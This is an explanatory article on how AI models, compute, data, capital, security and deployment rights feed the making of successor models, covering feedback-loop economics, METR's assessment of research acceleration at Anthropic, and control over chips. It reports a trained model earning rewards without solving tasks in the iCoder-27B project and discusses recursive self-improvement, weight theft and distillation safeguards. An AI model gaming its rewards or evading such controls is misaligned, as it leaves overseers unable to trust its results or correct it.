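# The recursive production complex behind AI: models, compute, data, energy, security and deployment rights

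## What goes into producing a better AI system

The recursive production complex behind AI is the set of linked inputs that companies and states need to make, protect and use better AI systems. These inputs are chips, data centres, electricity, data, existing models, research know-how, skilled people, capital, security, and the right to deploy a model. "Recursive" means that the output of production becomes an input. Steelmaking is slightly recursive because steel mills contain steel, but AI production is much more so because a finished model can write code, generate training data and run experiments for its successor.

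The AI model behind a chatbot or coding agent is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers. Software repeatedly feeds data through the model, measures how far the output is from a target, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Inference means running the finished model to produce text, code or other output. Compute is the computing capacity used to research, train and run models. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model, and making a copy costs almost nothing.

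### One model, from minerals to users

Claude Mythos 5, which the American company Anthropic launched in June 2026, is a convenient example because Anthropic published a good deal about how it trained, tested and released the model. Anthropic also offered the general public a version with the same weights but extra restrictions, called Claude Fable 5.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treats a model's capability as the result of a production function, which in economics is a rule that gives the output obtainable from given quantities of inputs, and traces those inputs backwards. A deployed model requires a trained model and the compute to serve it. The trained model is made from compute, data and algorithms. Compute requires chips, which combine logic, memory and packaging and are made using design software, lithography machines and fabrication tools. Chips and data centres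 run on electricity, which depends on mined and refined minerals. A firm that supplies an input is upstream of the firm that buys it, and the buyer is downstream because it sells nearer the final user. Minerals are therefore furthest upstream and the deployed model is furthest downstream.

A company such as Nvidia or AMD designs an AI chip, and a manufacturer such as TSMC makes it, using machines from suppliers such as ASML that print the circuit pattern onto silicon with light. Packaging then joins the logic to fast memory so that the two work as one part. If the supply of new chips stopped, a developer could keep running its existing models on its existing machines. But it could not easily train a much larger model, and every experiment would compete with paying customers for the same hardware.

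The chips go into a data centre, a building that houses them, connects them to each other and removes their heat. A large training run uses a great many chips that constantly exchange results, so the same chips would be far less useful if they were scattered among small, poorly connected sites. Even a finished data centre can't train models without electricity from the grid or its own generators.

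Producing a better system also takes data. In the model's system card, the technical report released with it, Anthropic describes a training mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which other models generated. A crawler called ClaudeBot collected the web pages, and the company removed duplicates and filtered the material. After this first stage, called pretraining, Anthropic used post-training to turn a general predictor of text into an assistant whose behaviour is meant to follow a written statement of values. Anthropic also hires workers through data platforms to choose the better of several answers, assess safety, and attack the model in search of weaknesses. Data gives training its target, so training cannot begin without it. The human judgements make it much easier for a developer to specify which of two fluent answers it wants.

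Developers already use existing models as a source of data and as programming tools. Claude now writes 90 per cent of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). If developers lost access to these models, production would continue much as it did in the early 2020s, when people wrote the code by hand, but it would need far more programmers to keep the same pace.

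Developers need research know-how to combine these inputs. Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides building a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability available) into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training run. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. A developer with plenty of chips but poor methods would waste electricity on a mediocre model. Developers disclose little of their know-how, which is a sign of its value. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI report on a new model's launch, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

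Before release, Anthropic tested copies of the model from several points in training, including a version without the safeguards that lead it to refuse harmful requests, and brought in outside testers. Testing doesn't itself add capability, but developers need it to know whether a new model is better than the old one and what restrictions its release requires. They also use the results in the next round of research.

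### What comes back

Once a model is in use, three things can return to the start of the process: money, information from users, and the work of the model itself.

Customers' payments for one generation of AI models help pay for the machines that will train and run later ones. Anthropic took in $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), a report on the amended filing for the company's stock-market listing. The company's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure.

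Whether user data improve the next model depends on contracts and privacy promises as well as on the number of users. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives user data that improve upstream models as an example of the feedback loops common in the industry. But at the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic told business customers that it would keep their traffic for 30 days and would not train new models on it. The company wanted the records to improve the model's safeguards by detecting new kinds of attack and reducing false alarms.

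A model can contribute to its developer's work before customers have access to it, and even if it is never released. This use of a model inside the company that developed it is called internal deployment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing before their November 2026 release, these successors to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 helped the company's engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

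A little notation makes the recursion exact. Write M₁ for the current model and M₂ for its successor, C for compute, X for data and A for algorithms. Akimitsu's step from inputs to trained model is then

M₂ = g(C, X, A)

and this chain runs in one direction only. It bends into a loop because each term on the right depends partly on M₁. The current model generates some of X. It does some of the work that yields A. Through revenue, it pays for some of C. How strong the loop is depends on how much each term grows when M₁ gets better, and the formula leaves that open. If C depended on little except the pace at which factories and power lines go up, a brilliant M₁ would change it only slowly.

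### Why money and people belong on the list

The inputs to AI are usually listed as compute, data and algorithms. Developers also need capital, which the list omits because training runs don't consume dollars. They have to promise payment for chips and buildings years before the model that will use them exists. Anthropic's commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, though they stretch over roughly two decades and revenue has been growing very fast.

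Compute also costs less for buyers who can commit to multi-year contracts. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo reports that the filing attributes the change mainly to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme and to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. A developer without the funds or credit for long contracts would have to pay the higher price or do without the compute.

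Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the first version of the filing, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so it had not yet spent most of the money. The unspent money seems to serve largely as backing, giving a data-centre owner reason to believe that the tenant will still be paying in ten years. Financing can also be circular, as Cen and colleagues point out. One company invests in a second, the second in a third, and the third in the first, which can inflate the market value of all of them without adding any chips.

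The usual list of inputs includes algorithms but leaves out the skilled people who find them. In the June 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not seem close to being able to substitute for its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones, even after extensive use inside the company. Favaro and Clark argue that people's remaining advantage is judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach has hit a dead end. They also report that as models wrote more code, people could not review it fast enough, and review became a bottleneck. A developer that lost its researchers in mid-2026 would still have had very productive models, but nobody well placed to direct them. That may change as models improve, and if it does, compute will matter more relative to skilled people.

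### Security and the right to deploy

Security and a licence to sell are inputs to AI development over several generations of models, because both affect what a developer has available for the next training run. For a single run, they are only conditions of doing business, since neither makes the model more capable.

Security keeps the other inputs exclusive. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer keeps the model but loses exclusive access to it, after spending heavily on compute, data and salaries. The thief still needs compute to run the model, but avoids the cost of creating it. Anthropic wrote that a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the unrestricted biological capabilities of Mythos 5, for instance by stealing the weights. The company did not think that such states were prioritizing attacks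 of this kind.

A rival can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Fable 5 therefore runs alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for forbidden uses. When they detect attempted distillation in the ordinary Claude apps, an older and weaker model answers instead. Other classifiers look for requests for help building frontier models, such as designing the software that trains a model across many machines. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic says the technical barrier is for safety, because other developers might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Whatever the motive, the barrier only makes sense if a model is valuable for making other models.

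A deployment right is the legal or contractual power to run, sell, modify, restrict or withdraw a model. It lets the holder use the model's weights to earn revenue, gather user data and do research work. For example, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights but different permissions. At launch anyone could use Fable 5, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software, and planned to widen access in consultation with the US government. Anthropic later suspended access to both models, then restored it. A suspension doesn't change the weights, chips or staff, but it stops sales of the model and the flow of information from its users.

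The right to sell a model is of little use without the compute to run it. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans only until 22 June 2026 and planned to restore it as a standard feature once it had enough capacity. A developer may also have the right to use a model internally but not to sell it, in which case it can keep using the model for research but can't earn revenue from selling it.

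### Three neighbouring ideas

People often describe AI production as the "AI stack", layers of technology that each depend on the ones below, with minerals and power at the bottom and applications at the top. The stack is useful for tracing these dependencies, but it doesn't show who owns each layer, so one company that owns four layers looks the same as four separate companies. It also doesn't show how finished models help produce new ones.

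Cen and colleagues define the AI supply chain as a graph in which each node is an organisation and each link is a relationship between two of them, such as supply, investment, ownership or partnership. Starting from 36 model developers, they used more than 13,000 public documents to map links among about 9,700 organisations. The map contains loops, and they observe that "upstream" and "downstream" lose their meaning inside a loop. For example, a cloud company that rents machines to a model developer and uses that developer's models is both upstream and downstream of it. But a map of links between organisations cannot easily show what happens inside one of them. When Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write the code for the next Claude, the whole loop sits within a single node, and it is arguably the most important loop in the industry. The production complex includes links both between organisations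 and within them.

Readers are most likely to confuse the recursive production complex with recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Favaro and Clark use "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and say that this has not yet happened. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop" in this sense as the core of Anthropic's business plan.

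Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is and points out that something has to supply the signal by which a system judges whether it has improved. Much of that signal now comes from outside the model, from test results, paid graders and researchers. The chips and power also come from outside. The production complex is already recursive, with people at every stage. Strict self-improvement would remove the people but leave the fabs (chip factories), grids and contracts in place. Anthropic's essay also allows that chip fabrication, grid expansion or the bandwidth between machines could limit progress. Even with fully automated research, according to the essay, the pace would depend on the compute available and how quickly AI systems found more efficient ways to use it.

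## How AI models speed up the making of their successors

Some of a model's contributions to its successor take effect much sooner than others. Anthropic's engineers can start using a new version of Claude as soon as it finishes training, but a power plant that the model's revenue helps pay for may not start running for years.

### Software, chip design and physical output

In their 2025 essay *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought distinguished three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, code and data that go into their successors, which can then run on the same chips. In the chip-design loop, AI systems help engineers design chips that do more computation for the same money or power. In the production loop, AI systems and robots help build more chips and, by extension,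 the factories and power plants that the chips depend on.

The software loop is the fastest. Developers can use a new training method in their next run, and a more efficient way of serving a model can take effect within days. A full cycle, in which a better model helps to make a still better one, takes months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) assumes half a year. The individual gains can be small. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms, which found changes that cut the training time of a large language model by 1 per cent. Halving the training time would take about seventy successive gains of that size.

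A chip team usually needs a year or more to turn a plan into a finished design, and manufacturing then takes months. With packaging, testing and installation included, a reasonable guess for the whole chip-design loop is two to three years. AI tools could shorten the design work considerably, but they can't do much to shorten manufacturing. The production loop is slower still, because chip factories tend to take three years or more to build and equip, and power plants and transmission lines can take longer.

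All three loops act on quantities that were already growing quickly before AI systems helped much. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), puts past annual growth at about 1.5-fold for computation per dollar, 2.5-fold for spending on AI hardware, and threefold for algorithmic efficiency. Multiplied together and rounded down, these rates give roughly tenfold annual growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Feedback from AI speeds up this growth only if it pushes one of the rates above its old trend.

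### When an improvement grows from one cycle to the next

Burtsev's equations cover the whole system that develops AI, including the people in it, and describe its capability with a single number, x:

dx/dt = r · f(x) · e^Φ

Here r is the baseline speed of research, f(x) falls as research gets harder, and Φ is the boost from AI help. Today's boost depends on the system's capability some time ago, because an improvement has to go through a development cycle before it can help.

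Four quantities determine what happens next. Recursive gain, a, is how much an extra unit of capability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. Closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain that survives review, testing and integration and reaches a successor. The end-to-end delay, τ, is the time from an improvement to its return as higher research productivity. Frontier hardness, h, is the rate at which research productivity falls as the easier ideas run out. (Burtsev writes hardness as σ, but economists use that letter for the elasticity of substitution.) Small improvements grow from cycle to cycle if

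R = χa / h > 1

The ratio R works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. An epidemic grows when each case causes more than one new case. Suppose a developer's models get slightly better. Research productivity rises by χa times the improvement, after a delay, and falls by h times the improvement because the remaining problems are harder. If the rise is larger than the fall, the improvement more than replaces itself.

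Closure and autonomy are different. The shortage of code reviewers that Favaro and Clark described at Anthropic lowers closure because some of the models' work is held up before it can be used. Faster human review would raise closure without making the models more autonomous. A fully autonomous agent would still have low closure if its results kept failing their tests.

In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R rises and then falls. The gain is 3, closure is 0.5 and hardness is 2 at the start, so R is 0.75 and improvements fade. As models get better, closure rises to about 0.88 while hardness rises only to 2.5, so R reaches about 1.06. Later, closure is close to 1, but hardness has reached 4 and R is back near 0.75. The system is far more capable than at the start, but it has stopped amplifying its own improvements. A new architecture or scientific insight could open up easier problems and start another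 round of amplification.

Burtsev then uses the equations to calculate when AI would reach two illustrative thresholds, artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning broad competence) and artificial superintelligence (ASI, a much higher level). With no feedback, the system reaches AGI after 24 years, a figure Burtsev chose to match expert surveys, and ASI after 96. With a gain of 0.5, R never rises above 1, so the feedback never becomes self-amplifying, but it still brings AGI forward by about 2.7 years and ASI by about 22. With a gain of 15, AGI arrives after 4.5 years and ASI less than half a year later. These dates shouldn't be read as forecasts, since nobody has directly measured gain, closure or hardness.

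However much research a developer does per month, the delay τ keeps a small improvement from growing faster than a rate of ln R / τ. If R is 1.5 and the delay is half a year, the improvement takes at least ten months to double. With a delay of three years, which might be typical of building factories, it takes at least five years. This difference is the main reason discussions of sudden acceleration focus on software.

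Extra money, chips or staff raise the baseline speed r, which isn't part of R. A developer can therefore make very fast progress while R is below 1, and R can pass 1 without any visible jump in the results. Improvements also spread between companies through publications, shared tools and hiring. If two developers each have an R of 0.8 on their own, and each passes on improvements that add another 0.3 to the other, the pair has a combined R of 1.1, which is enough to sustain a loop that neither could sustain alone.

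### The acceleration at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on the software loop is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. They also examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

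METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. Scores on the index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

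The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. In the first case, some of the apparent acceleration is an error in the starting point. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on many of the tests, which makes further gains hard to measure.

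The estimated speed-up depends partly on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Scores from internal models make that reading much harder to defend, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. Few people had expected so large a speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

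There is little public evidence on how much of this comes from AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and stressed that the guess was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, though researchers at Anthropic described early signs that this might change soon.

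Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, and disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

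In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The evidence as a whole makes a substantial acceleration likely, but the claim that AI caused most of it rests largely on METR's judgement of material that the public can't see.

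### iCoder-27B, a partly closed loop

METR's figures describe the overall pace at one company. *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single development project in much more detail. The researchers, from the Chinese company DP Technology, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions, asked how little human involvement an AI agent needs to develop a competitive model. The result was iCoder-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters (weights) that specialises in register-transfer code, which engineers use to describe a chip's circuits, and GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips.

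The agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, running in the company's coding tool Codex. It started from an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, and built a set of programming tasks whose answers software could check. It then trained the model in three stages. In the first, the model learned from verified solutions to problems it had been failing. In the second, it attempted tasks with extra hints and learned to produce the better answers without the hints. In the third, it learned by trial and error, with automatic tests supplying the reward.

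When the training objective collapsed, the agent redesigned the learning rule. Later, the model earned rewards without solving the tasks, the checking programs gave some false verdicts, and long answers degenerated. The agent responded by changing the reward rules, the optimisation and the length limits. This was research in a fairly ordinary sense, since nobody had given the agent the final recipe.

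But people chose the agent's goal, the order of the training stages and the criteria for finishing. They wrote reusable code and instructions, which Yang and colleagues call research skills, for preparing data, running jobs on a cluster and diagnosing failures. They also gave it the starting tasks and trusted programs for checking answers. The agent needed human permission to use new datasets or teacher models, change what counted as correct, or take actions outside the project, and people kept the authority to release the model.

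The finished model scored 68.0 on RTLLM, a test of chip-design code, compared with 49.6 for the model it started from, 66.0 for GPT-5.5 and 64.7 for Claude Opus 4.8. On the second level of KernelBench, a test of GPU kernels, the share of correct answers rose from 28 to 74 per cent. The work was considerably larger in scale than earlier studies of agents that train models, which had mostly used models of about four billion parameters and allowed ten hours on a single chip. The domain was also favourable, because a computer can run a circuit description or a kernel to check whether it works, whereas many questions in frontier research take an expensive training run to answer.

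In Burtsev's terms, the project reached fairly high closure within a narrow area. The recursion was still incomplete because GPT-5.6-Sol improved a different, smaller model rather than itself. Completing it would require OpenAI to use iCoder's kernels or chip designs in its own work, or to apply the same procedure to a successor of GPT-5.6-Sol. Since iCoder writes both kernels and chip-design code, it could in principle contribute to both the software and chip-design loops.

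### What scarce compute does to the gain

Suppose that AI gives a developer the equivalent of ten times as many researchers, but no more machines on which to run experiments. How much faster does research go? Whitfill and Wu use a standard economic formula, the constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is the compute available for research, L is research labour by people or AI, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more labour makes up for less compute. Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements, each of limited use without the other, when σ is below 1. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^γ · L^(1−γ).

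With equal weights and fixed compute, extra labour has these effects on output:

| Elasticity σ | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 1.98-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | none |
| 2 | 4.3-fold | 30-fold | none |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in labour achieves most of what any amount of labour could, because compute becomes the bottleneck. The limit also depends on the weights. If compute had a weight of a quarter instead of a half, the limit at this elasticity would be four times the original output.

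More thinking can replace some experiments, since researchers can design tests more carefully, discard weak ideas earlier and try things out on small models. But some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, so researchers eventually have to run large experiments too. How far thinking can replace experiments matters a lot for the software loop. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, AI labour alone can produce explosive growth in algorithm quality only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. In that case human researchers could have produced the explosion without AI, which seems implausible.

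To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 and looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their baseline estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. When they instead measured compute as the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate dropped to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make near-frontier experiments and labour perfect complements.

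The two results differ because, relative to rising wages, the price of computation fell sharply while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Firms devoted a growing share of their spending to computation as its price fell, which is what they would do if it could replace staff. Experiments near the frontier became more expensive because frontier models grew so quickly, but firms spent a larger share on those too, as they would if researchers couldn't do without them.

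Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations and no direct figures for most firms' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption especially weakens the second estimate. It fixes the number of frontier experiments a firm can run, and it puts nearly the same quantity on both sides of the regression, which tends to hide any effect of prices. But if the baseline were right, accounting for training compute should not have changed its estimate, and it clearly did. The data also end before AI did much of the research.

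Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes another, indirect estimate by working backwards from the doubling of overall progress in METR's assessment. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Overall progress combines better software with more training compute, so if only software progress sped up, it must have more than doubled its pace, perhaps reaching two and a half to three times the earlier rate. Allowing for doubt about the size and cause of the acceleration, Cotra uses two to three. With an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, research labour must then have risen by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up ideas faster, which brings the figure to around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

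The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the elasticity is 1, because Cotra assumed that value. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of AI labour could make software progress two and a half times faster. If progress did speed up that much, either compute and labour are easier to substitute for each other than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or labour has more weight than compute, or Anthropic gave its researchers much more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that isn't quite the same as compute for experiments.

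Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is perhaps the most important finding for the compute debate, but it is among the hardest to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

A newer economic paper, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves out compute for experiments and considers the limited compute available to run AI researchers. In this account, progress can feed on itself only if AI improves in two ways at once. It must become capable of a larger share of research tasks, or the tasks that only people can do will limit progress. It must also get more work out of each chip, or the same machines will be spread more thinly as AI takes on more tasks. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61 between different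 research tasks, so this is not a new estimate of how well labour replaces experiments.

Improvements in capability and efficiency each have a rate of return, and both rates must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. Tadepalli puts the return on capability at 3.45 and the return on efficiency at 1.07 (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52). Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of simulations that varied all the uncertain inputs. It occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The rate of efficiency progress is therefore the most useful thing for outsiders to know, but developers mostly keep it secret.

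### Better tools or self-improvement?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that AI is improving itself. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and programmers use compilers (programs that turn human-written code into machine instructions) to write better compilers, but neither practice led to runaway improvement. In industries from farming to semiconductors, ideas have become harder to find, and keeping growth steady has taken more and more research effort. On this view, Claude is a very good tool, like a compiler, and people at Anthropic still do the improving.

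In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) concede that a loose definition of self-improvement would apply to almost any technology in human history. They ask instead whether progress in AI could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. The answer depends on how strongly each advance in AI speeds up the next, and full automation of research is neither necessary nor sufficient for such acceleration. If each round of progress makes the next round harder by more than AI helps, even fully automated research will slow down.

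The best reply to the sceptic is that AI can supply research labour, which earlier tools couldn't do on any significant scale. Better compilers and chip-design software make each engineer more productive but don't add engineers. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, research labour with ordinary tools is the number of human researchers, H. Once an AI system can do a researcher's job, labour becomes H + AK/c, where A is the quality of the algorithms, K the compute for running the system, and c the compute that one AI researcher would need if A were 1. Better algorithms then enlarge the research workforce on the same chips, and that workforce finds better algorithms.

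That reply describes what happens when AI can replace researchers, but Anthropic judged in June that Mythos 5 couldn't yet replace its senior ones. Some estimates also support the sceptic for now. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. From the speed-ups that engineers report, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. They published this in September 2026, before METR's findings, and say the figure has recently been rising.

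So AI may well be making research much faster without yet having started a self-sustaining process. Even if such a process starts, Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to eventually slow it, so that growth follows an S-curve, as it usually does in finite systems. Nobody knows at what level of capability growth would level off.

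## What control over an input means and how concentration is measured

No matter how much AI models help build their successors, a developer still needs chips, electricity and data-centre space, which other companies often own. Controlling an input means deciding who may use it and on what terms. The owner usually has this control, but a government that licenses exports also has some control over goods it never owned.

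### What a holder can do

The simplest form of control over an input is the power to withhold it. China put gallium, a metal used in some chips, under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu reports that the price outside China then rose sharply.

A holder can also keep supplying and charge more. This does more harm when one monopolist sells to another, a result Akimitsu takes from the economist Joseph Spengler's 1950 work. Suppose a product costs nothing to make and customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p. A single company that made both the input and the product would charge 50 and sell 50 units. If the input and the product are sold by separate monopolists, the first charges 50 for the input, the second charges 75 for the product, and customers buy only 25 units. Together the two companies earn 1,875 instead of 2,500, so a merger could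 benefit both them and their customers.

Some holders attach conditions instead, such as Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build competing models. Governments can also attach conditions to other people's sales. Cen and colleagues report that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia got permission to sell its H200 chip in China.

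Suppliers also learn about their customers. A cloud company knows how much computing each customer rents and when, which may reveal a large training run long before the customer announces it. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, the political scientists whose terms Akimitsu borrows, call this advantage of sitting at the centre of a network the "panopticon effect", and the ability to cut others off the "chokepoint effect". American competition authorities treat such knowledge as a possible harm. Under their 2023 guidelines, a merger can lessen competition if it gives the merged firm more visibility into rivals' sensitive information, according to Hogan Lovells' *FTC and DOJ finalize new merger guidelines articulating expansive theories of enforcement*. Outsiders may never notice a supplier watching its customers, because it can do so while serving them all on equal terms.

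Finally, a holder that competes with its own customers can favour itself by denying them the input, or by supplying it late, in smaller amounts or on worse terms. Economists call this foreclosure. Google and Anthropic are competitors, yet public documents describe one of them supplying the other in 34 of the 48 months that Cen and colleagues covered. If chips ran short, Google could serve its own researchers first. Foreclosure is the main reason to worry about the kind of merger that looks beneficial under Spengler's arithmetic, since the merged company may charge its own customers less while cutting rivals off from their supplier.

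### When control becomes leverage

A chokepoint is an input that users need, cannot replace quickly, and can get from only one or a few holders. It gives a holder leverage only if the holder can also bear the consequences of refusing to supply it, and any of these conditions can fail to hold.

Users who cannot do without an input may still be able to use less of it. Akimitsu cites a US Department of Energy estimate that manufacturers of certain magnets would use about 43 per cent less heavy rare earth material per magnet if its price doubled. No developer can train or run a large model without chips, but Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict on whether more research labour could make up for a shortage of them.

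Some inputs can be replaced much faster than others. China refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt, but battery makers have been moving to a cobalt-free chemistry, whose share of the electric-vehicle battery market rose from about 10 per cent in 2020 to more than 55 per cent in 2025. No comparable substitute has emerged for the machines that print the finest circuits, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Akimitsu also points to research on natural disasters, in which a stricken supplier's customers suffered most when the input was specific and hard to replace. What counts as slow depends on the user. Many industries could tolerate a two-year interruption, but that is a long time in AI, where Anthropic replaced its leading model within five months in 2026.

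The number of parties that control an input depends on who decides whether a buyer can have it. If three companies make a component, a buyer turned away by one can go to the other two. But if all three follow the same government's export rules, that government can block the buyer from all of them.

The last condition, that the holder can refuse without losing much, gets the least attention. The world produced only about 909 tonnes of primary gallium in 2025, so China gives up little by restricting sales. Microsoft, by contrast, could cut off OpenAI's computing but would lose one of its largest customers. In 2025 OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Cen and colleagues. A refusal may also provoke retaliation, and it gives everyone else a reason to find another source. Since China's controls of 2023, companies have announced projects to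 recover gallium in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States.

### Why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is the input a government could best use to oversee AI development, because it has four useful properties. They compare compute to uranium.

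Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling, storage and networking, and it needs a large building, permits and a grid connection. Compute is also excludable, since whoever has the chips can disconnect a user, and two users can't use the same computing time. Data and algorithms are harder to withhold because, once they are published, anyone can download and copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, with very few companies designing the chips, manufacturing them and building the tools for making them.

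Sastry and colleagues rate the other inputs, and the finished model, on the same properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

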